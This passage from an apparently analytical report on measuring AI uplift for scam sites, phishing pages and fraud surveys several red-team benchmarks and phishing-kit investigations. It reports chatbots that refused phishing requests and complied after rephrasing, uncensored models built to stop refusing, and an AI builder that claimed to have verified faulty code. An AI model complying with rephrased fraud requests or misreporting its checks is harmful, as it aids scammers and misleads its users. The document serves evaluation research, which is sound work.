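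A website trial needs to measure at least three skills separately. Coding skill affects whether someone can build and correct the site. System administration, the work of setting up and running servers, affects whether they can put it online and restore it after a failure. Skill with AI affects how much help they get from the assistant. These skills do not always go together. The hacking newcomer in Schachner and Wachter's study had years of experience operating computer systems. Recording only that this person was a "novice" would have left out the skill that may have made the agent useful.

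Short practical tests would be more reliable than asking people to rate themselves. Shen and Tamkin had everyone write a small program without AI before the main tasks, and adjusted their analysis for how long it took. Researchers could also have participants restart a stopped test server, and give them an AI-written page with a mistake they have to notice and get the AI to correct. Everyone should take all three tests, including people who will later work without AI, so that researchers can compare people who are equally good at using AI but differ in whether they have it.

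Researchers should also keep each person's skill score instead of dividing people into two tiers, because two tiers would treat someone just below the boundary as a complete beginner. Randomly assigning people within bands of similar skill would then prevent the AI group from getting most of the experienced server administrators by chance.

### When an agent does the work

Coding agents may make some of these distinctions less important. The agents that Sperisen and colleagues re-tested on RAND's challenges needed almost no help, so a novice and an expert who gave them the same instructions might do equally well. If everyone can finish a task with the agent, novices gain more, because more of them would have failed without it. The gap between novices and experts then closes completely, with everyone scoring at the ceiling.

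The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a broader version of this argument in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). For most of history, he writes, skill and ability were the same thing, because people could do only what they had learned to do. Computers separated the two, letting "script kiddies" attack systems with programs they did not understand, and AI is widening the gap much faster. He adds that long professional training usually also teaches ethical norms, so people who gain the ability without the training may be less restrained. This argument is plausible for doctors and engineers, his main examples, but less so for cybercriminals, many of whom learned their skills in order to commit crimes.

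Schneier says that AI systems still do better in the hands of skilled attackers, even as they need less and less direction. In a 2026 analysis of how people misuse its models, Anthropic found that what separates low-risk from high-risk actors is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning how they organise the AI's work. This supports measuring skill with AI separately from technical skill. However, the analysis covers only the misuse that Anthropic has detected, and more skilled users may be better at avoiding detection.

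The user's own knowledge matters most when the agent gets something wrong. *FlowCheck* (2026) tested three AI systems on four web applications, including a shop with discount codes. The researchers asked each system to build each application, add a feature, reorganise the code and change a feature. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system. The test shows how often a user will face a fault, but because the researchers used fixed instructions, it doesn't show whether a novice could get the fault repaired.

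There is less evidence on repair. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a non-professional who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the AI without understanding them. Experienced developers, by contrast, reviewed the code and corrected it by hand when the AI went wrong. Similarly, in Shen and Tamkin's study, the four participants who kept asking the chatbot to find or check for faults took 31 minutes on average, while the four who let it write everything took less than 20. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who were already struggling may have asked for more repairs.

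Newer products seem to require less skill from the user. In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), a team of two tested and corrected a database application that Google's AI had written. The AI made serious design errors while repeatedly stating that it had verified its code. A non-developer did about 80 per cent of the work, and the team considered the final application free of bugs. The paper concludes that non-developers can achieve the same result, but a developer did the rest of the work, which may have included the hardest repairs.

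The non-developer contributed persistent testing, which depends more on patience and a clear idea of what the application should do than on programming ability. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, draws a similar view from a survey of 331 Microsoft developers. More than a third described using AI for work that had previously been beyond them. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so the user has to provide the judgement.

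Running a site takes more judgement when its faults are hard to see. A broken form on a scam page is obvious, but on a market a payment might go through while the seller's balance stays wrong, and nobody would notice until sellers complained. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers, novices and professionals agreed to a similar degree that AI-written code can look correct but behave incorrectly, but they could only report faults they had noticed. A trial could test this by giving novices and experienced administrators the same agent and the same book shop, with one obvious fault and one silent error in the balances. If the novices fixed the obvious fault as quickly as the administrators but missed the silent one more often, agents would have closed the skill gap between the two groups for running a scam page but not for running a market.

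## Tests that ask a model to build a scam site

Researchers who want to study actual scam pages usually test the model without human participants. They ask it for a fake page, or for advice on running a fraud, and grade the response. They don't need a bookshop or any other proxy task, because a page that never leaves their computers deceives nobody. But such a test measures how well the AI performs alone, which is not part of the uplift ratio.

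### An early benchmark of three products

In April 2025, the security company Guardio tested two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, and the AI site builder Lovable as a novice scammer might use them. In the imagined campaign, described in Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025), a text message leads the victim to a fake Microsoft login page that collects the password. The testers used free accounts and took each product through the same decision tree of prepared requests. They first asked for the whole campaign, then for improvements in five areas, including the page's likeness to the original, its hosting and the storage of stolen passwords.

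Each product could receive up to 380 points, for complying and for the quality of its output. Guardio converted the points to a resistance score from 0 to 10, where 10 means highly resistant to abuse. ChatGPT scored 8.0, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8. The Hacker News' *Lovable AI VibeScamming* (2025) gives the same figures. If the conversion was linear, these scores correspond to about 76, 217 and 312 points.

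Lovable answered the first request with a convincing page that was already online, which earned all 50 points for that step. It declined to store passwords or send messages at that stage, but it stored passwords later in the test. ChatGPT and Claude both refused the first request and complied after the testers rephrased it, earning 25 points each. For hosting, Lovable received 19 points out of 20, Claude 11 and ChatGPT 4.

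This scoring mixes willingness with quality, so a product can appear resistant because it refuses or because its pages are poor. For example, ChatGPT's first page had no working submit button, which counted in its favour. Lovable's hosting points partly reflect a service it provides to every customer. Guardio tested only one campaign and reported no repeat runs, although models often answer the same request differently. Guardio also sells protection against scams, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger.

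The products have changed since, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest. *Scamlexity*, a later Guardio report on AI browsers, describes a convincing fake Walmart shop that Guardio made with a single request to Lovable. Neither report measures how often criminals use site builders this way. Measuring that requires records of live sites.

### Pages that load and pages that work

A later study, *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Bissyande, 2026), tested whether coding agents would build fake sites for spear-phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person or organisation. It reports giving 40 models five requests each, for 200 attempts. The agents worked from a picture of the target site in an ordinary code editor, where they could create files and run commands without waiting for approval. An attempt succeeded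 if the resulting site started without errors and displayed a page. The results table lists only 37 models, 21 of which succeeded at least once.

Five attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. A model with a true success rate of 55 per cent would succeed in all five about one time in twenty, and a model with a true rate of 45 per cent would fail all five equally often.

Malloy and Bissyande measured how closely each site resembled the original by comparing screenshots pixel by pixel. They then rescaled the results so that the best site scored 100 per cent and the worst scored 0, which means a site could score 100 per cent without being identical to the original. The agent running GPT-5-Codex averaged 100 per cent, GPT-5 96 per cent and GPT-5.2-Codex 92 per cent, while no model outside OpenAI's GPT family exceeded 31 per cent. Pixel comparison can also lower a site's score for differences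 that a person would barely notice, such as a login box slightly lower on the screen.

The success rates do not separate refusal from inability. Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 scored zero because they judged the request dangerous and stopped. The Llama models also scored zero, because they mostly described how to build the site instead of issuing the commands to build it. The paper states in one place that no model refused, and a reader who relied on that sentence would mistake Opus 4.5's refusal for inability. Some other zeros came from sites that almost worked. Many of the failed sites needed only small changes to run, but the researchers did not make them because they wanted to imitate a user who cannot program.

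In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 models imitate the login pages of an online shop, a payment service, a social network and a bank. Four of the models were "uncensored", meaning that someone had altered an openly available model to stop it from refusing requests. For every page that displayed, software entered an invented password, submitted the form and checked whether the program behind the page had saved the password.

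| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 30,192 | | 100% |
| Model did not refuse | 29,217 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Page displayed properly | 28,121 | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| Page saved the password | 10,889 | 38.7% | 36.1% |

A test that stopped when the page appeared would have measured a success rate of 93 per cent instead of 36 per cent. Of the 17,232 pages that displayed but did not work, 7,061 accepted the form without an error but saved nothing. A beginner who only looked at the page would not notice this fault. On another 4,028 pages, nothing happened when the software tried to submit the form.

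Of the pages that displayed, 89.7 per cent of GPT-4.1's worked, compared with 79.1 per cent of Llama 4's and 70.9 per cent of Gemini's. The uncensored models almost never refused, but even with openly criminal requests their success rates rarely exceeded 45 per cent. The uncensored models were all fairly small, and Ji and colleagues limit their conclusion to models of that size. A large uncensored model could both comply with such requests and produce working pages.

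A refusal rate alone can understate how often a model fails to produce a working scam site. GPT-5 refused about 19 per cent of requests, but only 27 per cent ended in a working page, compared with 85 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. Many of its pages were generic login forms that did not name the company. In 347 cases, the page's code sent visitors to the genuine site without saving anything. Ji and colleagues cautiously suggest that this pattern may suppress harmful behaviour. If so, GPT-5 often withheld the harmful part while appearing to comply.

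Ji and colleagues had 61 people rate how closely a sample of pages resembled the originals. The average rating was 2.02 out of 5, and the best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 3.05. The raters saw both pages side by side, which makes differences easier to spot than they would be for a victim who sees only the fake, so a page with a low rating could still deceive people. Even a close copy can fail, because some victims will notice a strange web address or distrust the message that sent them there.

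After inspecting the first results, the researchers also helped the models redo 9,383 outputs, almost a third of the total. Two researchers looked for problems such as missing brand elements or wrong layouts, added instructions to the requests and generated the pages again. A persistent scammer might do the same, but would need to recognise the problem and know what to ask for. The low refusal rate does not show how the commercial models would have answered an openly criminal request, because only the uncensored models received requests that contained the word "phishing".

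Ji and colleagues compared the AI-written pages with 64 real phishing kits for the same four companies. Of the kits, 37 (57.8 per cent) worked, a rate that GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Gemini all exceeded. But the researchers could not test 13 of the kits because they had no destination filled in for the stolen passwords. Excluding those 13 raises the kits' success rate to 73 per cent, slightly above Gemini's. The researchers also used different checks, looking for a saved file with the AI pages and a valid destination with the kits. The results support the claim that the best models write fake login pages about as reliably as these kits, but they do not support a precise ranking.

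### Why refusal rates from different tests do not match

Many other tests measure only whether a model refuses. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public sets of requests for malicious code, ranging from 100 to 12,662 requests. Most of the requests concern malware, and phishing is one of 22 categories compiled from the sets. Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different sets are not comparable because each set contains a different mixture of requests.

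RMCBench, one of the thirteen, illustrates the problem. It tested 11 models, which together refused 40.4 per cent of requests described in words but only 11.5 per cent of those that supplied existing code to work on. The overall refusal rate was 28.7 per cent because about 60 per cent of the requests were of the first kind. If the two kinds had been equally common, the overall rate would have been 25.9 per cent with no change in the models' behaviour.

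Young and Moody also cite their own unpublished work on thirteen coding models. These models refused requests for harmful information more often than they refused matched requests for harmful code, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If most of the test requests were for information, a developer could therefore report a high refusal rate for a model that still writes harmful code fairly readily.

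Someone, or some program, also has to decide what counts as a refusal. None of the thirteen sets comes with a measure of agreement between independent raters on these labels. A common measure is kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each label 90 per cent of responses as refusals, they would agree on 82 per cent of all responses by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so actual agreement of 90 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.44. Raters are especially likely to disagree about responses like GPT-5's generic login forms, which one might call a refusal and another compliance. Automatic graders can repeat the same mistakes thousands of times. One test set's AI grader was checked against expert labels and matched them on about 80 per cent of responses.

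### Four different measurements

When a model is asked to build a scam site, its result on one measure can be poor evidence of its result on another. A refusal rate measures whether the model is willing to answer, visual likeness concerns only how the page looks, and working code means that the page does its job when someone uses it. A usable operation also has to reach victims, stay online long enough and bring in money that the operator can spend.

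The table shows how far each website test went.

| Test | Refusal | Likeness | Working code | Usable operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardio Labs | Part of a combined score | Testers' judgement | Testers' judgement | Graded hosting and messages, but ran no campaign |
| Malloy and Bissyande | Noted for two models | Pixel comparison | Page loads | Not tested |
| Ji and colleagues | Share of requests refused | Ratings by 61 people | Page saves a test password | Not tested |

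The uncensored models in Ji and colleagues' study were willing but often unable to do the task. GPT-5-Codex made the closest copies in Malloy and Bissyande's test, but only two of its five sites ran. Young and Moody describe a similar gap in JAWS-Bench, the only one of the thirteen sets with separate scores for compliance, attack success, correct syntax and whether the code ran. Coding agents accepted 61 per cent of written requests on average, but only 27 per cent resulted in code that ran from start to finish.

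A page that passes the first three checks may still be useless. For instance, Guardio's testers obtained programs for sending fraudulent text messages, but noted that the messaging service would immediately suspend an account that sent them. The testers did not try to message anyone, and could not lawfully have done so.

Researchers also need to apply all the checks to the same pages. If 40 per cent of a model's pages look convincing and 40 per cent work, the share that do both could be anywhere from zero to 40 per cent. Separate averages for likeness and function don't show how many pages do both, so the most useful single figure is the share of requests that led to a page passing every check.

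### Grading help with a whole fraud

AISI has tested models on whole frauds, not just web pages. For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts on three kinds of fraud: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. They wrote versions of each for three offender profiles: an individual with few technical skills, one with technical knowledge, and an organised group. Each test followed the fraud through six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, with two fixed requests per stage. Half of the request sequences stated a criminal aim and half concealed it.

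The researchers collected 20,088 responses from 14 models. An AI grader scored each one on two six-level scales. The first, actionability, measures whether the response contains material an offender could use directly. The second measures whether it provides information beyond what a web search would. Level 1 on both scales is a refusal. Level 2 is generic material on the first scale and the equivalent of basic search results on the second. Level 4 means ready-to-use material or detailed guidance.

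Responses scored 1 or 2 in 88.5 per cent of cases for actionability and 67.5 per cent for information. They scored 4 or higher in only 5.6 per cent of cases for actionability and 7.5 per cent for information. Uncensored models scored 4 or higher more often, in 22.5 per cent of cases for actionability and 10.7 per cent for information. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that the text-based models tested provide limited practical help, with most responses either refusing or offering no more than a basic internet search would.

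This study partly remedies the weaknesses of simpler tests, because it specifies who the offender is, covers more than one step of the crime and estimates what the model adds beyond a search engine. However, experts judged what a web search would find without anyone running one, and the researchers built those judgements into the scale. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that a measured comparison would strengthen their conclusions.

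The headline figures also combine responses that an uplift study should separate. A model that refuses and a model that repeats the first page of search results both score low, but a change in safeguards could make the first much more helpful. Nearly a third of responses scored 3 or higher on information, meaning the grader considered them at least better organised than manual research. Concealing the criminal aim raised the average score by 0.86 levels on actionability and 1.20 on information. An offender who noticed this would stop sending openly criminal requests, so the pooled results probably understate the help available to someone with a little persistence.

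The offender profile hardly affected the scores. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the largest difference between profiles was 0.35, compared with 4.82 between AI models. But the profiles changed only the requests, and no novice or expert had to judge or use the answers, so this result does not show that an offender's skill makes little difference to uplift.

With so many responses, the intervals around the two main percentages extend at most about 0.3 percentage points either way. They describe uncertainty about these scenarios, not about fraud in general. Three kinds of fraud are too few to show much about how the results would change with a fourth. Mai and colleagues mention document forgery as a common crime that might produce different results.

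The study covered only written answers, so it excludes coding agents, as well as the images, voice and video that feature in much of the reported AI fraud. The two highest levels of actionability require a tool that carries out tasks for the offender, and very few responses reached them. An agent that can write, run and correct such a tool might reach those levels more often. The finding of little help beyond web search therefore applies to text from models available in 2025, not to agents that build websites.

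AISI found that safety training determined how much help a model gave, and that larger or newer models were not consistently more helpful. Ji and colleagues found that the uncensored models were the least useful and that a commercial model did best. Both findings can be right because the tasks had different obstacles. Even a small model can write a plausible message from a fake admirer, so its usefulness depends mainly on whether it refuses. A login page needs several pieces of code to work together, and the small uncensored models often could not manage that.

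### How these tests can overstate uplift

Red-teaming tends to overstate uplift when the testers know more than the people they represent. Guardio's staff study phishing professionally and already knew which parts a campaign needs. Ji and colleagues' requests included technical instructions for connecting the page to the program behind it, a program that an untrained scammer might not know existed. A response can also look useful to an expert who fills in its gaps, while a novice would get stuck on the first one.

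Testers may also search for a success and then report it as if it were typical. If each request has a 5 per cent chance of producing a usable page, a tester who makes 20 independent requests has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. The tester could then truthfully report that the model "can build a scam page", even though someone who asks once would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting one. Testers who use fixed requests, as Mai and colleagues did, avoid this problem because they count every response.

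Even a perfectly realistic test lacks a baseline for what people can do without AI. In Ji and colleagues' study, 36 per cent of requests led to a working page. Suppose novices using the models would succeed at the same rate. If 5 per cent of them could build such a page without AI, the uplift would be 31 percentage points. If 36 per cent could, the uplift would be zero, although the red-team result would be the same. If half could, perhaps with a kit, using only the AI would lower their success rate.

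Finally, these tests stop at the model's output, before anyone has to find victims or move money. Some studies go further, including one cited by Mai and colleagues in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11 per cent of the older volunteers who received them. This measures an effect on people, which is closer to actual harm than a grade for the email's text, but it does not show how many volunteers a human-written email would have deceived.

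### How they can understate uplift

Real users can continue past the point where these tests stop. Mai and colleagues sent two requests per stage, regardless of how the model answered. A person could have asked about anything still unclear or switched to another product. Malloy and Bissyande counted sites as failures even when a small change would have made them run. An ordinary user of a coding agent would paste in the error message and ask for a fix, without needing to understand the code.

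Average scores are also a poor guide to what someone who can choose the model could build. Across all 14 models, 36 per cent of Ji and colleagues' requests ended in a working page, but for GPT-4.1 the figure was 85 per cent. An offender who tries several models, or reads other people's recommendations, will have a success rate closer to GPT-4.1's. Likewise, even a high average refusal rate across products can delay an offender by only an afternoon, because one permissive product may be enough.

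Tests also tend to leave out requests that look harmless. An anonymous market, for example, needs mostly the same code as a lawful shop, and a model has no reason to refuse to write that code. In most of the thirteen sets that Young and Moody reviewed, the requests are recognisably harmful, even if some are disguised. Only three sets include requests that look harmless on their own, and none of those is about building a market. A coding agent could therefore refuse every request in all thirteen sets and still write most of the software for an anonymous market.

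This omission is probably more serious for markets than for phishing pages. A model can recognise a page that imitates a named bank, but the code for a market looks suspicious only when someone explains what the market will sell. A test made up of openly harmful requests would therefore be a particularly poor guide to uplift for markets, which are more complex and where AI could make the greater difference.

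An old test can also understate what newer models can do. Ji and colleagues had each model write its code without running it. An agent could easily detect many of the failures they recorded by submitting a test password and looking for the saved file. By the time their paper appeared in 2026, agents that test their own work were in wide use, and OpenAI had released several models newer than GPT-5.

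The errors in opposite directions do not cancel out predictably. Expert testers might raise the measured success rate by 20 points and early stopping might lower it by 30, or the sizes might be reversed. Evaluators cannot tell which from the test itself, so they cannot correct a red-team result with a standard discount.

### What these tests are good for

The main defence of red-teaming is that it is cheap and fast enough to repeat for every new model. In Ji and colleagues' study, an average response from GPT-5 took 93 seconds and cost $0.71, while one from Gemini took 22 seconds and cost $0.002. All 2,072 requests to GPT-5 would have cost about $1,500, not counting the researchers' time. The laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, and a company that releases a new model every few months cannot wait for a trial of each one.

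Red-teaming is also well suited to comparing safeguards. If testers send the same requests to a model before and after a change, their expertise does not explain the difference in results. Suppose they send 500 requests, and the new version refuses 60 that the old one answered and answers 20 that the old one refused. The refusal rate has risen by 40 out of 500, or 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 11. That is good evidence that the new safeguard works better on requests of this kind. Testing lawful requests at the same time would show whether it also blocks honest web developers more often.

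Such a comparison loses its value if the developer has trained the model on the test. Young and Moody report that all thirteen sets are openly available, so a model could learn to refuse those requests without becoming more cautious in general. Evaluators should keep some requests private and write new ones regularly. They should check finished pages as well as refusals, since GPT-5's results show that a safeguard can work by leaving out the harmful function.

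A thorough red-team test can also help evaluators decide where to spend the budget for a human trial. If experts with plenty of time really try and still cannot get an agent to build a working market, novices are unlikely to manage it with the same agent, and the trial can wait. If the agent builds one in ten minutes, the evaluators still do not know the uplift, but they know that a trial to measure it is worth the money.

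### Adding a comparison without AI

To measure uplift, researchers running a red-team test must also include people who attempt the same task without the AI. For a fake login page, they could use an invented company and a closed network. They would randomly assign half of the participants to use the AI and give everyone the same time, search engine and tutorials. Ji and colleagues' software could then check every finished page the same way, and raters who did not know who had used the AI could judge how closely each page resembled the one it imitated.

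The people without AI are the essential addition. Having novices operate the model would correct for the testers' expertise, but it would not show what those novices could have done with a tutorial instead. Asking experts what they think a novice could do, which is roughly how Mai and colleagues handled web search, would not be enough either. If the concern is substitution, some people in each half would also need a harmless imitation of a kit.

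AISI's method would be fairly easy to extend. Researchers could have one group answer the questions from the 12 requests with a search engine and another group answer them with a search engine and a model. Graders would then score all the answers on the existing scales without knowing which group they came from. If 25 per cent of answers scored 3 or higher without AI and 40 per cent did with it, the uplift in useful information would be 15 percentage points. To detect that difference with 95 per cent power, researchers would need about 250 people per group if each person answered one question. If each person answered all 12, they would need fewer people but more answers, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

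A third group could work on the invented company's page under supervision, using a version of the model without safeguards. If 10 per cent of people succeeded without AI, 20 per cent with the ordinary model and 45 per cent with the model without safeguards, the safeguards would have removed 25 of the 35 percentage points of potential uplift. This reduction can't be calculated from refusal rates, because it depends on what people do after the model refuses. The page would have to resemble a scam closely enough to trigger the safeguards, or both AI groups would receive the same help.

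## Whether existing kits already do the job

A trial that leaves out kits can overstate how much AI helps people who could buy a kit. The size of the error depends on how useful kits are compared with AI and how many people can get one.

### What forum members used

The forum study by Hughes and colleagues has the most evidence on what people use. They searched their archive of underground posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers closely read 3,203 of these threads: 300 from a random sample, 300 from a random sample spread across topics, and 2,603 that an AI model had flagged as relevant to vibe coding. One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

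People with little skill got little out of vibe coding and found pre-made scripts more useful. Forum members sell these scripts, or give them away once they no longer work well. People who use a script don't run into refusals and don't have to describe or debug a program. Members who had tried AI coding warned that a beginner would not know which part of the code had broken, or even how to ask the AI to fix it.

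People who could already program did report saving time, mostly on generic tasks and often in lawful jobs or hobby projects. For them, AI replaced searching for error messages and checking cheat sheets. A search engine is therefore a reasonable baseline for skilled users, but a trial that gives novices only a search engine leaves out the scripts that novices on these forums relied on.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that coding "was not a rate limiting step" for criminal businesses, which had already automated much of their technical work with ready-made resources. AI was most useful in schemes that earn very little per attempt, such as filling blogs with text to collect advertising revenue. Even there, people mostly put the AI's text into existing website templates.

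Scam pages may be an exception to the finding about vibe coding. One forum member advised others against AI coding because it had eroded their own skills, but thought it could be viable for phishing and for scams where nobody cares about code quality. This is a single post, but the reasoning is sound. Much of the scepticism on the forums concerned malware, which has to get past antivirus programs, or projects that someone would have to maintain for years. A short-lived scam page doesn't have to meet either requirement.

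### Why the 1.9 per cent figure is unreliable

The AI model labelled 1,821 of the 97,895 threads, or 1.9 per cent, as "using vibe coding". Hughes and colleagues reject this label, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of cybercriminals who program with AI. They read the flagged threads and found that about 80 per cent did concern AI or vibe coding, but that the model had almost always put them in the wrong category. It confused people who used vibe coding with people who merely discussed it or said that it had changed how they worked.

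Adding the categories together does not produce a usable figure either. If 80 per cent of the 2,603 flagged threads were relevant, that would be about 2,080, or 2.1 per cent of all 97,895 threads. But the researchers did not estimate how many relevant threads the model had missed. If 2 per cent of the 95,292 unflagged threads were relevant, there would be another 1,900, and the share would nearly double. The total is also a questionable denominator, because the search terms included "model" and "prompt" and one matching post was enough to bring in a whole thread, so many of the threads may have had nothing to do with AI.

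The flagged threads are more useful for close reading. They made up 81 per cent of the close-reading sample and tended to be long, detailed discussions of AI coding. If novices had been succeeding with it and writing about it, their accounts should have appeared in these threads. Finding so few of them there is better evidence than finding few in a random sample.

### What silence on the forums can mean

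The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups and large professional organisations. It also misses people who talk only in private, and those who succeed may have good reason not to post about it. The data end in December 2025, before the 2026 coding agents that solved RAND's hacking challenges in under an hour each.

Hughes and colleagues reply that real gains would have shown up on the forums. Someone who had found a reliable way to commit crimes with AI could sell it as a tool or service, or gain status by writing a guide. The forums are still large, active markets, so methods that succeeded elsewhere should have reached them too. But the researchers found no serious tools with built-in AI for sale, no market for AI services that set up servers or run illicit businesses, and hardly any guides to using AI to program for crime.

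This is a good argument about anything people can sell, but it is weaker for a novice who has an AI make one scam page, because anyone who might have bought the page could ask the same AI. In a similar case in the paper, some forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces. Others generally told them to use lawful AI companies' agents, so no criminal market in such bots developed. A lack of sales can therefore mean either that AI isn't useful or that it is so easy to get that nobody needs to pay a criminal for it.

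A lack of discussion is also ambiguous. Threads about writing articles with AI became less common over the period, and Hughes and colleagues suggest this was because the method had started to work well. A lack of threads about coding could have the same explanation, although the complaints the researchers read make this less likely.

Some of the AI products that were missing in 2025 appeared soon after the data ended. In April 2026, a seller introduced a phishing service called BlueKit on a prominent cybercrime forum, according to Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026). The absence of AI products in 2025 therefore doesn't show that the 2026 market lacks them. Sellers have reason to advertise AI whether or not it helps anyone, so the new products aren't evidence that it does. The researchers told industry "don't panic yet" in the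 University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*.

### What kits include and cost

Some scammers can build their sites with ordinary commercial software instead of buying from a criminal supplier. *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions* (Markovic, 2026) describes more than 100 websites that sell AI products of doubtful origin, some under the names of well-known brands, at prices that reach $2,000 a year or more. Security researchers traced the sites to a commercial starter kit that includes user accounts, billing, file storage and site management tools. The kit has a one-time price of $249, plus about $2 for each additional template. The sites share identical files and similar developer email addresses, so one operator or group probably runs them all. If the licence allows unlimited reuse and each site has its own template,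 100 sites would cost about $450, or $4.50 each, before hosting and web addresses.

Kits designed for fraud can also be cheap. Malwarebytes' *New turnkey kit makes it easy for anyone to become a scammer* (2026) describes a $500 kit, sold on a forum, for running a fake sale of a cryptocurrency under Tesla's name. The buyer gets a finished site in several languages that shows each victim an invented balance. A control panel lets the buyer track victims, raise their balances and send them demands for further fees. The kit supplies at least part of the software for a scam like Tai Chang's, but not the people who talk to the victims.

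A coding agent could probably write a similar site for much less. The best model's applications in the benchmark by Tran and colleagues cost about $12 each. But someone who buys the kit does not have to know that a scam of this kind needs a control panel, or test whether the panel works. The seller also had good reviews from earlier customers, which is more assurance than a novice has about code an AI has just written.

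EvilTokens costs more because its operators provide a continuing service. Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365* lists a price of $1,500 plus $500 a month, or as much as $7,500 for the first year. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) mentions subscriptions from $600 to $1,500. Customers use the service to trick people into granting access to their Microsoft accounts. According to mnemonic's *EvilTokens*, the service also includes customer support and tools for sending messages, and uses AI to write the messages and search the stolen mailboxes for valuable conversations. Victims sign in on Microsoft's genuine website, so a trial in which novices build a fake login page would provide little evidence of how much AI helps with this kind of attack.

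Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reports that attacks of this type rose by 1,380 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. SC Media attributes the rise to EvilTokens, and largely to its use of AI. But the figure covers all such attacks, whoever carried them out. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that Huntress linked much of the activity to subscription services in general. Microsoft calls EvilTokens a key driver of these attacks but attributes the higher success rate of one large campaign to automation. EvilTokens first appeared in mid-February 2026, according to Cyber Security News, and offered a packaged service, automation and AI together. The overall rise therefore can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

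BlueKit gives customers a choice of fake login pages and a single dashboard for running them. It advertised more than 40 templates in April 2026, according to *Meet Bluekit* (2026) by the security company Varonis. Malwarebytes found that by September it offered 176 versions imitating 97 brands. Varonis got access to the service and asked its AI assistant for a complete campaign against an executive at an invented company. The assistant produced a reasonable outline, but the text was generic and there were placeholders instead of links and images. The testers could use only the default model, an altered version of Meta's Llama; the stronger commercial models on the menu needed further configuration. At least in that test, BlueKit's ready-made pages were far more useful to a customer than its AI.

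Other new products also use AI largely to write messages. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $6,000 kit that rewrites scam emails when spam filters stop them. *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, 2026) reports on another service, which has an "AI Studio" and uses AI to write its lures. Sellers may be adding AI to the messages because they have already automated the pages. *LogoKit Phishing Kit Screenshots Victim Sites in Real Time* (Mascellino, 2026), for instance, describes a kit that builds a separate page for each victim from live screenshots of the real website, which it can take without a language model.

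People can also make money from scam sites that someone else runs. KrebsOnSecurity's *Affiliates Flock to ‘Soulless’ Scam Gambling Machine* (2025) attributes the spread of hundreds of polished scam gambling sites to a single affiliate programme. Members of such programmes typically promote a ready-made product for a share of the takings, so they have little reason to ask an AI to build a site.

### Markets and abuse platforms

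These cases all concern scams and phishing, not software for anonymous markets, and Hughes and colleagues give no price for any of them. The cases therefore cannot show how many would-be market operators could buy what they need, or how well it would work.

The $249 starter kit shares some parts with a market, such as accounts and billing. But it is meant for a single seller, and a lawful payment company would be unlikely to process payments for drugs. A market like Incognito also needs software that holds deposits and pays many sellers. Anyone who buys such software from a criminal risks having the deposits stolen through a backdoor the criminal left in it. A novice would be no better at finding a backdoor than at finding mistakes in an AI's code.

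The only price in the forum study related to abuse platforms is from 2023, when a forum member offered to use AI to turn photographs of women into nude images for $1 each, or $75 for 90. That price is for making abusive images, so we can't infer from it what a platform for distributing them would cost, or whether its operators could buy one ready-made.

### How AI and kits affect each other

Having an AI write a scam site instead of buying the $500 one is substitution, and it mainly saves money. It could matter more if AI-written sites were cheap enough to replace every day, but at $4.50 a site, the operator of the fake subscription sites could already replace them almost that often.

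AI can also help a buyer adapt a kit. Some of the fake subscription sites still displayed the kit's demonstration banners, and one had the word "boilerplate" in the name of a paid plan. An AI could have found these mistakes in minutes. It might also repair broken kits. Of the 51 real phishing kits that Ji and colleagues could test, 14 did not work. In a trial, this help would appear as a higher success rate among people with both AI and a kit than among people with only the kit.

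A trial would miss much of the effect if AI mainly helps the people who make kits. Researchers at mnemonic judge that the developers of EvilTokens used AI to build the service. If they are right, all of its customers benefit from AI coding, including those who never use an AI themselves. A trial that gave a kit like this to both groups would include this benefit in the baseline, so the measured uplift would be too low. For kits with a built-in AI assistant, the trial would also need a version with the assistant switched off.

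It is difficult to tell how often AI helps developers build these kits. Varonis noticed how quickly BlueKit's developer was adding features but did not attribute the speed to AI. If kit prices fell for years, that would be one sign that AI was making development cheaper, though competition between sellers could also lower them.

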